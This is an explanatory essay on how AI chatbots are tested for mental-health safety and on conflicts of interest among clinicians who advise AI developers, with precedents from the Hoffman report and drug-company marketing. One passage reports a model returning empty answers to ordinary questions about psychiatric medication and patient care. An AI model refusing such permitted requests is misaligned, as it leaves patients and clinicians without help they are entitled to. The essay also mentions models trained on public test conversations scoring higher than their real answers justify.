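Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked experts to review some of their automated judge's verdicts, and the majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Kappa was 0.667, which implies that chance agreement was about 50%. This is encouraging, and higher than the agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, but the tasks were different, and the majority view of several experts is more consistent than any one expert's. Their work on ImpactBench covered subjects such as learning and privacy as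 well as mental health, so the result does not measure how well a judge would do on suicidal messages alone.

The judge still disagreed with the experts in one case out of six. If those mistakes were spread evenly across types of conversation, they would probably do little harm to a comparison between two models. But if most of them involved people who only hint at suicide, the judge could look reliable overall while missing the failures that clinicians care about most. A developer could show which is the case by publishing the agreement rate for each type of conversation.

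### Testing a model on mental health

HealthBench conversations are not labelled by medical specialty, so a developer can report a strong overall score without anyone knowing how the model did in psychiatry. Flathers and colleagues, a Boston team with no outside funding, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use the test in their model reports. The team set out to separate the mental-health conversations from the rest.

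A language model screened all 5,000 conversations, and the three clinicians then reviewed its selection without seeing its labels. The researchers had included 150 conversations that the model had rejected, and the clinicians accepted nine of these, or 6%. This was above the team's limit of 5%, so the researchers searched the rejected conversations again. The second check found one wrongly rejected conversation in 25. They finished with 610 conversations, 12.2% of the original set.

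The largest group, 112 conversations, was about mental health during pregnancy and after birth. Only 19 were about suicide or self-harm. A model could handle all 19 badly and still get a respectable average, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle the situations behind the lawsuits.

The team then tested 20 models. The top five, from Moonshot, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were statistically tied, with scores between 0.610 and 0.627 out of 1. Clinicians had selected the conversations and physicians had written the rubrics, but automated judges graded all 12,200 answers.

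Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, refused to respond in ten conversations, returning an empty answer each time. Most of these conversations were about psychiatric medication or came from clinicians asking about patient care, and the empty answers scored near or below zero. A company's lawyers might think it is safe to say nothing about medication, while a psychiatrist might worry that the patient will then stop taking it. Flathers and colleagues took no position on which refusals were right and warned that none of their scores should count as evidence that a model is safe for mental-health support.

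OpenAI has since worked with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts to develop a larger test of its own, the open benchmark presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026). The company says most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria written in advance, which left out much of what people talk about, such as everyday stress or caring for someone else.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short news item written by an AI model, reports that the test has 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages, ranging from ordinary worries to emergencies, with users who include teenagers, adults and carers. It also reports that the experts come from 22 countries and that the rubrics contain 5,262 weighted criteria. That is a little over four criteria per conversation, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench, so one clinician's decision about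 one criterion can change a score more. According to DoNews, OpenAI stresses that the test cannot replace professional medical services.

An open test lets outsiders check the company. Any hospital team can run MentalHealthBench on a new model, or examine the test itself, as the Boston team did with HealthBench. But a developer can train a model on the test's public conversations, on purpose or by accident, and the model's score will then improve more than its answers to real people do.

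OpenAI began using the benchmark almost immediately in its system cards, which are reports on the tests a developer has run on a model. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month, both have a section on MentalHealthBench. Both also cover tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad answers, a method that outside evaluators such as Transluce also use. These tests matter because a model can respond well to one alarming message and still respond badly after an hour of pressure.

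### Setting the pass mark and releasing the model

Someone has to choose a pass mark to decide from a benchmark score whether a model is ready, and the choice of judge can affect which models pass. Flathers and colleagues used three automated judges that ranked the 20 models in almost the same order but gave different average scores, from about 0.48 for the strictest to about 0.60 for the most lenient. With a pass mark of 0.55, an average model would pass or fail depending on which judge the company had picked.

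On OpenAI's automated suicide and self-harm test, the new GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of the difficult conversations. A clinician can judge how serious the failures in the other 9% are. Slightly clumsy answers may be tolerable, but not even one answer should help a person plan their death. In its October 2025 account, OpenAI reported the improvement but did not name a score below which it would have held the model back.

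The company has a good argument for releasing such a model anyway. People were already using the earlier GPT-5, which fell short in 23 of every 100 conversations on the same test, and waiting for a perfect replacement would have left them with the worse model. The comparison supports replacing the earlier model, but it doesn't show whether either one is good enough for a suicidal teenager to use.

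New models are not always better in this respect. In the Boston study, the newest models from three developers scored lower than their predecessors. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, against 0.620 for Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3 scored 0.568, against 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller, from 0.624 to 0.610. A rule that no new model may score lower than its predecessor would have stopped all three releases if the developers had applied it to this test. Whether to adopt such a rule is partly a clinical question, but following it would cost a company a great deal.

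The company also decides when to release a model and when to publish the clinicians' results. On 2 September, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), promising parental controls within a month and describing its work on distress as "guided by expert input". It released the improved GPT-5 model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and published the clinicians' results 24 days later. Outside psychiatrists therefore could not read the results before people began using the model.

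Users' preferences can also affect the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", part of its effort to recognise risks that only become clear over time. It reported that users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between answers with the summaries and answers without them. If users had clearly preferred answers without the summaries, the company would have had to decide how much popularity to give up for the sake of safety.

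A psychologist who rates answers for OpenAI might persuade the company to add a criterion to a rubric, such as asking about sleep when a user sounds manic. An automated judge could apply it to thousands of answers, and the next model might ask more people about their sleep in a week than the psychologist will meet in a career. The psychologist might also think a score of 91% is far too low for suicidal users, but in its October 2025 post, OpenAI mentioned no role for its clinicians in setting a pass mark or approving a launch.

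## Conflict of interest and divided loyalty

A psychologist who thinks 91% is too low a score for suicidal users has to decide how hard to press the point with a company that may not renew the contract. Many psychologists would press it anyway, but they would still have a conflict of interest, because the term describes their position, not their behavior.

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to protect, such as patients' welfare or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is often money, but can also be promotion, recognition or a favour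 to a friend.

The committee drew on the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's earlier definition, from 1993, in which professional judgement "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary interest. The committee's word "risk" is better, because "tends" suggests that people in this position usually give way, and a conflict can exist even if very few do.

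For an embedded clinician, the primary interest is the safety of the people who talk to the chatbot. Secondary interests may include a salary, shares, another contract or a chance to study the company's data. The committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate within limits, and thought that rules focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship.

A psychiatrist has a conflict of interest if an AI company pays her and would like her to approve its chatbot's replies. The conflict exists before she reads any of them, so it is different from bias or corruption, although people often use the term as a polite name for either. Suppose she approves a reply to a man who hears voices. If she would approve almost any reply because she believes that chatbots are good for lonely people, she is biased, even if she has no tie to the company. If she thinks the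 reply is dangerous but approves it for a fee, she is corrupt. If she approves it and a colleague would not, they may simply disagree, as OpenAI's own clinicians did on roughly one answer in four.

### Why a sound judgement can still be conflicted

A football referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams may get every decision right. The league would still want a different referee, because the crowd can't tell whether a close call was honest.

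Outsiders usually can't discover a professional's motives, according to the National Academies committee, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. The committee also warned that influence may work without the person being aware of it. Professionals who are told they have a conflict often say they would never let money affect their work, but they may be wrong even if they are sincere. They also often ask people to look at their decisions instead, but the committee noted that most of the people affected can't judge those decisions, and those who can may find a mistake only after it has done damage.

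The committee's point about close calls is important for people who rate chatbot answers. A clinician might rate 1,000 answers, of which 250 could reasonably pass or fail. If she leaned neither way, she would pass half of these. If she passes 60% instead, 25 more answers pass, and the reported failure rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. A critic could check all 1,000 ratings without finding an indefensible one.

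For the same reason, the committee disliked policies that distinguish "actual" conflicts from "perceived" ones. The distinction implies that a conflict is real only once somebody has favoured the wrong interest, and outsiders can't see whether that has happened.

### Duties to two parties

A clinician has divided loyalty when they owe duties both to the people their work affects and to an employer or client whose interests may differ. Suppose a psychologist at a developer learns from an internal test that a new model handles suicidal teenagers badly in long conversations, and the company decides to release it anyway. She has promised to keep the company's secrets, but she also has some duty to the teenagers. Even if she had no financial interest in the company, she might not know whether to speak up.

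The National Academies committee described a closely related problem that it called a conflict of obligation, in which a person has two duties and can carry out only one. Its example was a doctor who must either keep a contagious patient's secret or protect someone the patient might infect. It is almost always clear which interest should win in a conflict of interest, but both duties in a conflict of obligation have a fair claim, and nobody can say in advance which should come first.

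Conflict of interest and divided loyalty need different solutions. A psychiatrist can resolve a financial conflict by selling her shares in the company. She would still have a duty of confidentiality, so she and the company would have to agree beforehand on when she may break it.

A clinician's duty to an AI company's users is less clear, since they are not her patients. They didn't choose her, and she will never meet them. Forensic psychiatrists have long faced a similar problem when examining people for courts, and they are expected to explain at the start that they are not acting as the person's doctor. A psychiatrist who rewrites a chatbot's policy on delusions has no similar opportunity to explain her role to the people the policy affects.

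Professional codes help a little. The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code requires a psychologist whose employer's demands conflict with the code to make the conflict known and take reasonable steps to resolve it. The code's general principles also cover the welfare of "other affected persons", which seems to include users, but these principles are aspirational and not enforceable.

A more recent paper shows how little of this guidance concerns clinicians who build chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (September 2026), Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, a work group of the association's psychotherapy division, wrote that a qualified human keeps final responsibility for clinical decisions, however sophisticated the tool. That rule is clear for a therapist who uses AI to draft notes. But when someone confides in ChatGPT, there is usually no therapist in charge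 of the case, and the psychologist who helped write the rubric does not fill that role.

A reasonable minimum would be for embedded clinicians to give honest advice, object to serious foreseeable harm and refuse to endorse safety claims they don't believe. The hardest case may be a contractor who realises that a transcript comes from a real person who is planning suicide. A therapist would have to act, but the contractor may not know who the person is and can do nothing unless the developer has set up a way to pass on the warning.

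### Four cases

A professor who serves unpaid on an AI developer's advisory council still has a conflict of interest if she hopes to study the company's conversation records. Access could bring her publications and a better job, and the company can withdraw that access. The National Academies committee thought that companies influence people mainly through money, since they can't award professional honours such as scientific prizes. That seems less true of AI, because a developer that holds the only records of how millions of distressed people talk to its chatbot can greatly advance researchers' careers by letting them study those records.

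A salaried psychiatrist who holds shares in her company has both a divided loyalty and a conflict of interest. She owes loyalty to her employer and care to its users, and her shares give her a financial interest in the company's success. The shares matter most when her advice could move their price. For example, if she owns $500,000 of shares and recommends delaying a major release, she would lose $15,000 if the delay cut their value by 3%. Selling the shares would remove that risk, but she would still draw a salary from the company.

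Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a member of OpenAI's council, is also co-founder and chief scientific officer of Arcade Therapeutics, and she creates digital games for mental health. A founder in this position could gain financially if ChatGPT left the mental-health market to smaller companies, or if OpenAI became a partner. A conflict of interest therefore need not make an adviser too lenient toward the developer. An adviser who is an officer of another company also has duties to that company, which makes it a third party to whom the adviser has obligations. Nothing public suggests that any of this has affected Dennis-Tiwary's advice.

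**A clinician who advises a developer and testifies in court.** An expert witness owes the court an honest opinion, whichever side pays. A psychiatrist who helped design ChatGPT's safeguards and then testifies that they were adequate is partly judging her own work, and she may hope for more work from OpenAI. If she testifies for a bereaved family instead, she may know things about the safeguards that she has promised not to reveal. The obvious solution is to find another witness, even though she might give scrupulously honest evidence in either case.

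### The Hoffman report

Professional associations can have conflicts of interest too. The most serious precedent concerns the American Psychological Association, now OpenAI's partner, and its dealings with the US Defense Department after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In June 2005 the American Psychological Association convened a task force on whether psychologists could ethically take part in interrogating prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. Detailed accounts of abuse were already public. The task force met for three days and concluded that psychologists could take part, within some ethical guidelines. The association's board adopted the report as policy less than a week later, in an emergency session.

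Critics accused the American Psychological Association (APA) of working with the government, and in November 2014 its board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at the firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. Hoffman and his colleagues reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They concluded in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) that APA officials, led by the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to issue loose guidelines that put no significant new limits on the department.

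For example, according to Hoffman and colleagues, an earlier draft of the guidelines would have barred psychologists from interrogation techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, although it had a large loophole. The final version replaced this ban with wording that a Defense Department official on the task force had written by hand. The guidelines still forbade torture and degrading treatment, but association officials knew the Bush administration was defining torture very narrowly.

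Hoffman and colleagues thought the association's main motive was to win the department's favour. The department was one of the largest employers of psychologists, gave them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts, and had run a project that trained some of them to prescribe psychiatric drugs. It was also deciding how large a part psychologists would play in intelligence work, and the association did not want them to lose the lead role to psychiatrists. Hoffman and colleagues named good publicity and the growth of the profession as further motives, and concluded that the association itself probably had a conflict of interest.

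Russ Newman, who ran the association's powerful practice directorate, was married to Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo. Hoffman and colleagues found that both influenced the process, and that officials who knew of the marriage neither disclosed the conflict of interest nor kept Newman out of the discussions.

The investigators also cleared the association of some charges. They found no evidence that its officials knew of the programme of "enhanced" interrogation, though they concluded that officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. Critics had suspected that the association rewrote part of its ethics code in 2002 to help interrogators, but Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes came before the attacks. The investigators could not compel anyone to testify, however, and had no security clearance.

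The American Psychological Association largely accepted the findings. In *Independent Review Cites Collusion Among APA Individuals and Defense Department Officials*, it announced changes in response to what it called individual collusion and organisational failures. In August 2015, its council voted 157 to 1 to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations.

The people Hoffman criticised rejected his findings. Newman and three retired military psychologists, Dunivin, Morgan Banks and Larry James, called his report "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief that ignores key facts", according to the Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report*. Their most substantial objection was that Hoffman had left out restrictive Defense Department rules that already governed interrogations in 2005. If those rules were as strict as the four claim, guidelines that merely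 matched them would look much less sinister. The society, which is the association's military division and a party to the dispute, also questioned the report's accuracy and completeness.

In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to consider these objections. Former chairs of its ethics committee wrote to the board about this conflict of interest. Their concern was reasonable, because an investigator reviewing complaints about his own report has a reputation to protect, however fair he tries to be.

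According to RCFP's *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023), Banks, Dunivin and James sued the association and the law firm for defamation, alleging that the report had falsely accused them of promoting torture. A trial court dismissed the suit under a District of Columbia law meant to stop lawsuits from silencing public debate. After a long appeal over the law's validity, the District's high court upheld it, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*. The law's validity is a separate question from whether Hoffman was right about the association's motives.

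### The association's work with OpenAI

In February 2025 the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, told a Federal Trade Commission panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, according to The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). He cited court cases about two teenagers who had used Character.AI. That September, Prinstein (2025) told a Senate committee on the association's behalf that children must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment".

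The association also argued that psychologists should help shape the technology. Wright (2025) told a House subcommittee in the same month that understanding human cognition and behaviour had to be central to how AI enters health care. In May 2026 the association took part in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' online event *How Can Tech Companies and Practitioners Work Together* (2026).

OpenAI announced its work with the association on 6 August 2026. The two organisations plan to write material that helps parents recognise when an adult should step in, and to make it available through schools. They also plan guidance for clinicians and school psychologists on how to spot overreliance on AI and what to do about it. They will bring together teenagers, families and professionals to discuss how young people use AI and where existing services fail them.

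OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether either party would pay the other, what the contract required or whether the association could publish findings that the company disliked. Those terms may be good, but unless they are disclosed, a parent who reads the guidance can't tell whether the association had final say over its content.

Evans had argued for this kind of work in June, when he said in an American Psychological Association news release that AI tools developed with mental-health scientists could help meet the growing demand for care, but that they worked best alongside a licensed human professional. In October he joined a panel on teenagers and AI at an OpenAI event, which the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, moderated. The panel also included Mathilde Cerioli of OpenAI's council and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties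 group. Langreo (2026) reported on the event in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*.

The partnership seems to have attracted little public criticism so far, and it would be unfair to treat it as a repeat of 2005. OpenAI announced it publicly, while Hoffman and colleagues described years of secret coordination with the Defense Department. The planned guidance is advice for families and clinicians, whereas the 2005 guidelines governed what psychologists could do to prisoners. There is also no public sign that psychologists depend on OpenAI for jobs and grants as they did on the department.

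But the association again has reasons to please a powerful partner. It wants psychologists to have a say in a technology that might otherwise develop without them, and good relations with OpenAI make that easier. OpenAI has a financial interest in how the guidance separates healthy use from overreliance, because a strict standard would mean advising many parents to cut down their children's use of ChatGPT.

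According to Hoffman, the 2005 guidelines failed largely because they were too vague to restrain anyone. Readers can check whether the new guidance is also too vague. Advice such as "encourage balanced use" would not conflict with OpenAI's interests. A list of specific signs that a teenager should stop using the chatbot would be more useful to parents, but OpenAI would have more reason to dislike it.

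### Whether to work with developers at all

Someone who thinks that clinicians should refuse developers' money could argue as follows:

1. The developer pays the clinician and can stop paying.
2. People who depend on a payer are at risk of favouring it, perhaps without noticing.
3. Outsiders can't see enough of the clinician's work to tell when this has happened.
4. Nobody should trust a judgement that carries this risk if they can't check it.
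5. So outsiders should not trust the paid clinician.

The first premise is usually true, although losing a small consulting fee hurts a professor much less than losing a salary hurts an employee. The second has good support, including evidence that drug-company payments are associated with favourable conclusions. At a developer, the company pays and the user bears the risk. In therapy, the patient who pays is also the person the therapist is supposed to help, so the premise does not count equally against therapists who take money from their patients.

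Whether the third premise holds depends on what the company publishes. Outsiders can run OpenAI's open mental-health benchmark and dispute its criteria, but they can't read a psychologist's private objections to a launch. The fourth premise is too strong because trust comes in degrees. A paid clinician who says the product is dangerous is more credible than one who says it is safe, since the first is speaking against their own interest. The argument does support the weaker but still important conclusion that a paid clinician's word should not be enough on its own to establish that a chatbot is safe.

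One argument for working with developers is that their products are already in use. By September 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, and they would not stop if every psychologist refused to advise OpenAI. The company would have less clinical knowledge to draw on when deciding how ChatGPT should reply to suicidal users, or would rely on the least scrupulous clinicians. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that their profession's influence depends on "sustained engagement" and not on "categorical refusal". Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also keep out useful people. Harvard's Ash Center reports that Thompson and a colleague, Archon Fung, criticised a decision to exclude an education economist from work on federal student loans because she had a student loan herself, as tens of millions of other Americans do.

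Psychologists who refuse to work for a developer can still try to influence its products by publishing research, testifying to legislators or advising regulators. In February 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay joined a new coalition to study AI's psychological harms and inform safer design (Fairplay, 2026). In October psychologists and civil-society leaders met at the University of North Carolina to discuss the same subject (AI Psychological Research Coalition, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). People who work outside developers keep more independence, but they generally can't see an unreleased model or change a rubric before training begins.

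Defenders of the 2005 policy also argued for engagement, saying that psychologists would help keep interrogations safe. But a psychologist can protect a prisoner only if the interrogators have to stop when the psychologist tells them to. Otherwise the psychologist's presence mainly makes the interrogation look respectable. A clinician with an offer from an AI developer can ask what would happen if they objected to a launch, and whether they could tell anyone outside the company about the objection.

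## What pharmaceutical medical affairs shows

For decades, drug companies have employed doctors and scientists to talk to other doctors about their products. Most of these experts work in medical affairs, the department that handles scientific exchange with the profession and should be separate from sales. Outsiders know a good deal about how well this separation works because lawsuits have brought thousands of pages of internal company documents into public archives. There is no such archive on how AI developers use their clinicians.

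### What the department does

Medical affairs departments developed over about half a century in response to rules separating medical from commercial work, according to *Fostering Competence in Medicines Development*, an article from an international federation of pharmaceutical physicians. They answer doctors' questions, run trials of drugs already on sale and award grants. They also plan publications, deciding which results to write up, for which journal and when. Companies also pay outside doctors for their opinions at advisory boards and build relationships with "key opinion leaders", the industry's term for specialists whose views influence their colleagues.

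The department's field staff are medical science liaisons. They visit doctors, as sales representatives do, but their job is to explain the evidence. The difference matters most when a doctor asks about an unapproved use. In the United States, doctors may prescribe most approved drugs for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, which is called off-label prescribing, but manufacturers may not promote those uses. If a neurologist asks whether an epilepsy drug helps with migraine, a sales representative has to pass the question on, while a liaison may describe the studies.

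That is useful, and the neurologist will probably trust the answer more because a scientist gave it. That trust also makes the liaison valuable to the sales department, which would like neurologists to hear about migraine even if they haven't asked.

To keep liaisons separate from sales, companies have them report to a medical director instead of a sales manager and don't tie their pay to sales. Most employers judge them by numbers such as meetings with influential doctors, presentations and days in the field, according to *Measuring the Impact of Medical Science Liaisons*. Judging them by activity removes the most obvious reward for selling, but a count of meetings doesn't show what the liaison said. Companies also have staff outside sales check slides and letters before doctors see them.

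US authorities also often require a company that settles a fraud case to sign a corporate integrity agreement, which commits it to training its staff and submitting to audits.

A series of clinical-trial scandals, beginning in 2012, pushed pharmaceutical companies in Japan to set up independent medical affairs departments. The scandals involved improper relationships between doctors and sales departments (Maeda, 2021, *Medical Affairs in Pharmaceutical Companies and Related Pharmaceutical Regulations in Japan*). This separation can also weaken. In the position statement *Promoting Best Practices for Medical Science Liaisons*, four associations of medical-affairs professionals warned that companies with fewer sales staff were creating jobs that combined medical and sales work.

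### How the separation failed at Parke-Davis

Parke-Davis, a division of the American company Warner-Lambert, had a separate medical department in the 1990s. In December 1993, the FDA approved the company's drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, only as an add-on to other drugs for adults with epilepsy, which was a small market.

The Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* describes how Parke-Davis managers compared the revenue they could expect from other uses of gabapentin with and without approval. For pain and psychiatric conditions, they chose not to seek approval. The patent had only a few years left, and approval might have helped cheap generic versions compete with a successor drug the company was developing. Parke-Davis was entitled not to apply, but it committed a crime by promoting the drug for those uses anyway.

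The liaisons belonged to the medical department, and their managers formally reported to its head. But they worked in five regional business units, each with its own sales staff and budget, and had little supervision from headquarters. One of the medical managers recorded a message telling every liaison in the northeast that "we want to sell Neurontin on pain". An organisation chart would not have revealed the problem, because the instruction went from a medical manager to medical staff.

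Parke-Davis also had a rule that liaisons could discuss unapproved uses only if the doctor raised the subject first. In a recorded message to colleagues, one liaison explained how to work with it. The sales representative could steer a doctor towards wanting to know more about pain, for example, and offer to bring in a researcher from medical affairs. The liaison would present the data, and the representative would then "close the doctor", which the liaison said liaisons couldn't do. This let them make a sale together while each kept roughly to their own job.

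David Franklin, a biochemist, became a liaison at Parke-Davis in 1996. The company told him to introduce himself to doctors, falsely, as a neurology specialist doing epilepsy research. He left within months and sued the company on the government's behalf, as US law allows private citizens to do. His case made public the documents, mostly from 1994 to 1998, that Steinman, Bero and colleagues (2006) analysed in *Narrative review: the promotion of gabapentin*. One researcher read every document, and the others checked a selection.

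Steinman and colleagues found that Parke-Davis had used meetings of advisers and consultants to deliver its sales message. One consultants' meeting took place at a Florida beach resort in April 1996. The company chose the doctors largely because they already prescribed a lot of epilepsy drugs. Steinman and colleagues also found that the company gave sales representatives "trending worksheets" to track how much those doctors prescribed before and after the event. About 100 doctors came, at a total cost of about $361,000, and each received $250 as well as travel, a hotel room and a yacht cruise.

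Real advisers give a company information, so the prosecutors looked for signs that Parke-Davis had received any. The company had held more than fifty such meetings in one six-month period, but it had few written reports on them, and managers seldom read those reports. For a meeting in Hawaii, it invited anaesthetists and deliberately left out epilepsy specialists, the doctors with the most reason to prescribe gabapentin for its approved use. The Department of Justice accepted that some of the company's meetings with doctors had a legitimate purpose.

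Checking materials in advance did little good either. In August 1997 the FDA refused to approve gabapentin as monotherapy for epilepsy, meaning as the only drug a patient takes for it. Staff then removed the word "monotherapy" from the titles of talks and from company-approved slides, but speakers kept covering the same subject, so anyone who checked only the titles would have approved the talks.

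Parke-Davis also paid for medical education that appeared independent. It made an undisclosed agreement with a company, Physicians World, and transferred some of its employees there to run its speakers' bureau. A division of Physicians World presented itself as an independent educator and, at Parke-Davis's request, created a course on treating chronic pain with epilepsy drugs. The course materials listed the teachers as having "no significant financial or other affiliation", although all of them were paid consultants to Parke-Davis.

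Even a clinical trial could serve as marketing. In a trial called STEPS, Parke-Davis paid more than 700 doctors $300 for each patient enrolled, and the doctors enrolled about three each. They raised the dose until the patient's seizures stopped or the dose reached twice the approved maximum. The trial had no control group, so it was weak evidence of whether higher doses worked. Company documents described the trial's purpose as teaching doctors to use higher doses and listed a larger market share as a sign of success. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, quotes later researchers who noted that the company, in its strategic plans, treated the trial itself, rather than its expected findings, as a marketing tool.

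Off-label uses grew from about 15% of gabapentin use in 1994 to 94% in 2002. Promotion did not cause all of this growth. Two good studies in 1997 supported gabapentin for certain kinds of pain, and the FDA later approved it for nerve pain after shingles. For bipolar disorder, though, a placebo worked at least as well as gabapentin in a study that Parke-Davis itself had sponsored. A doctor listening to a confident liaison would have had trouble telling which suggested uses had good evidence behind them.

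These accounts come from the company's opponents. Franklin's side supplied most of the documents, and three of the four researchers served as his unpaid expert witnesses, according to Tokar's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006). Prosecutors wrote the sentencing memorandum. But the recorded messages are the company's own, and Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay more than $430 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care Liability* (2004). The company admitted to one year of off-label marketing, while prosecutors alleged several, according to The Day's *Pfizer, other drug makers have history of breaking FDA rules*.

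Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, after most of this had happened. As part of the settlement, it accepted a corporate integrity agreement with audits of its marketing and of the department that answered doctors' questions. *Pfizer broke the law by promoting drugs for unapproved uses* reports that Michael Loucks, one of the prosecutors, learned years later that Pfizer managers had been breaking the promise to stop off-label marketing even before the plea was final. This shows that a company can sign such an agreement while its managers carry on as before. It does not prove that audits are useless, because nobody knows how Pfizer would have behaved without the agreement.

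### Guest authors and ghostwriters

A company can also use an expert's name. A guest author is an academic who signs a paper without having done enough of the work to count as its author. A ghostwriter is someone who writes a published paper but is not acknowledged in it. Stern and Lemmens (2011) explain in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* that the two often go together, with a company hiring a writer and then finding a professor to sign the result.

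Published papers were valuable to drug companies partly because FDA guidance allowed companies, under certain conditions, to give doctors peer-reviewed articles about unapproved uses. No rule required companies to publish all their findings, according to *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, a study of the gabapentin documents. When the results of two nearly identical gabapentin trials conflicted, the marketing team decided not to publish the negative one.

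Parke-Davis also paid medical-education companies between $13,375 and $18,000 for each article about gabapentin, including $1,000 for the doctor or pharmacist who signed it. One proposal listed 12 articles, each with a topic, a target journal and possible authors. Steinman and colleagues traced seven published articles to this kind of sponsorship, and six did not mention the author's fee. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) notes that four of the seven favoured the drug and three were neutral.

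*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx until 2004, as another well-documented case. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on about 250 documents from lawsuits over the drug. The documents described how Merck employees and hired firms prepared papers and then recruited academics as authors, often as first author. Of 24 published articles on clinical trials, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Review articles matter because busy doctors often read them instead of the trial reports.

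The best-known psychiatric case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 young people with depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored it. A 2001 paper implied that the drug was safe and effective for these patients, and McHenry says a ghostwriter worked on that paper. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

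In 2015 another team published a new analysis of Study 329. They obtained the original case report forms, the records that investigators had filled in for each patient, for 34% of the participants. The original results had listed some suicidal events under milder headings, such as unstable mood. After reclassifying these events, the team concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. A reader of the 2001 paper could not have discovered the mislabelling by checking its arithmetic, because the totals were calculated after the events had been labelled.

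The problem still affects research. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to examine how much older trials with serious data problems influenced their estimates.

### Financial ties in numbers

These cases came to light because somebody sued, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. Researchers estimate that by comparing large numbers of clinical trials.

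A 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 studies that compared trials with and without industry funding, more than 8,000 trials in total. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. An earlier review had found that industry-funded trials were 1.24 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.35, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 trials without industry funding reported success, about 62 of every 100 industry-funded trials would do so.

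More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) tried to separate personal payments to researchers, such as consulting fees, from funding to their institutions. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in leading journals in 2013 and looked for personal payments from the drug's manufacturer to the first and last authors. They searched the papers, other publications, patents and a public database of payments. In 132 of the trials, at least one of these authors had such a tie to the manufacturer.

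Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials with a tie (78%) and 33 of the 63 without one (52%). The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29 with a tie and 33 to 30 without, which gives an odds ratio of 3.23. After adjusting for who funded the trial, Ahn and colleagues got 3.57 (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). Adjusting for further features, such as the trial's size and design, hardly changed it. Among trials without industry funding, the odds ratio was 2.53, but the sample was so small that the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 15, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

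Ahn and colleagues say that their design can't establish causes, and the odds ratio of 3.57 does not mean that paying an investigator makes a positive result 3.57 times as likely. A company may hire investigators who already believe in its drug, or spend most on consultants for the drugs that look most promising. Negative trials by paid investigators may also go unpublished more often. Earlier studies of investigators' ties had conflicting results, partly because investigators with ties often have industry funding as well, as Lundh and Bero (2017) point out in *The ties that bind*. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding, but nobody can adjust for how promising a drug looked to the company beforehand.

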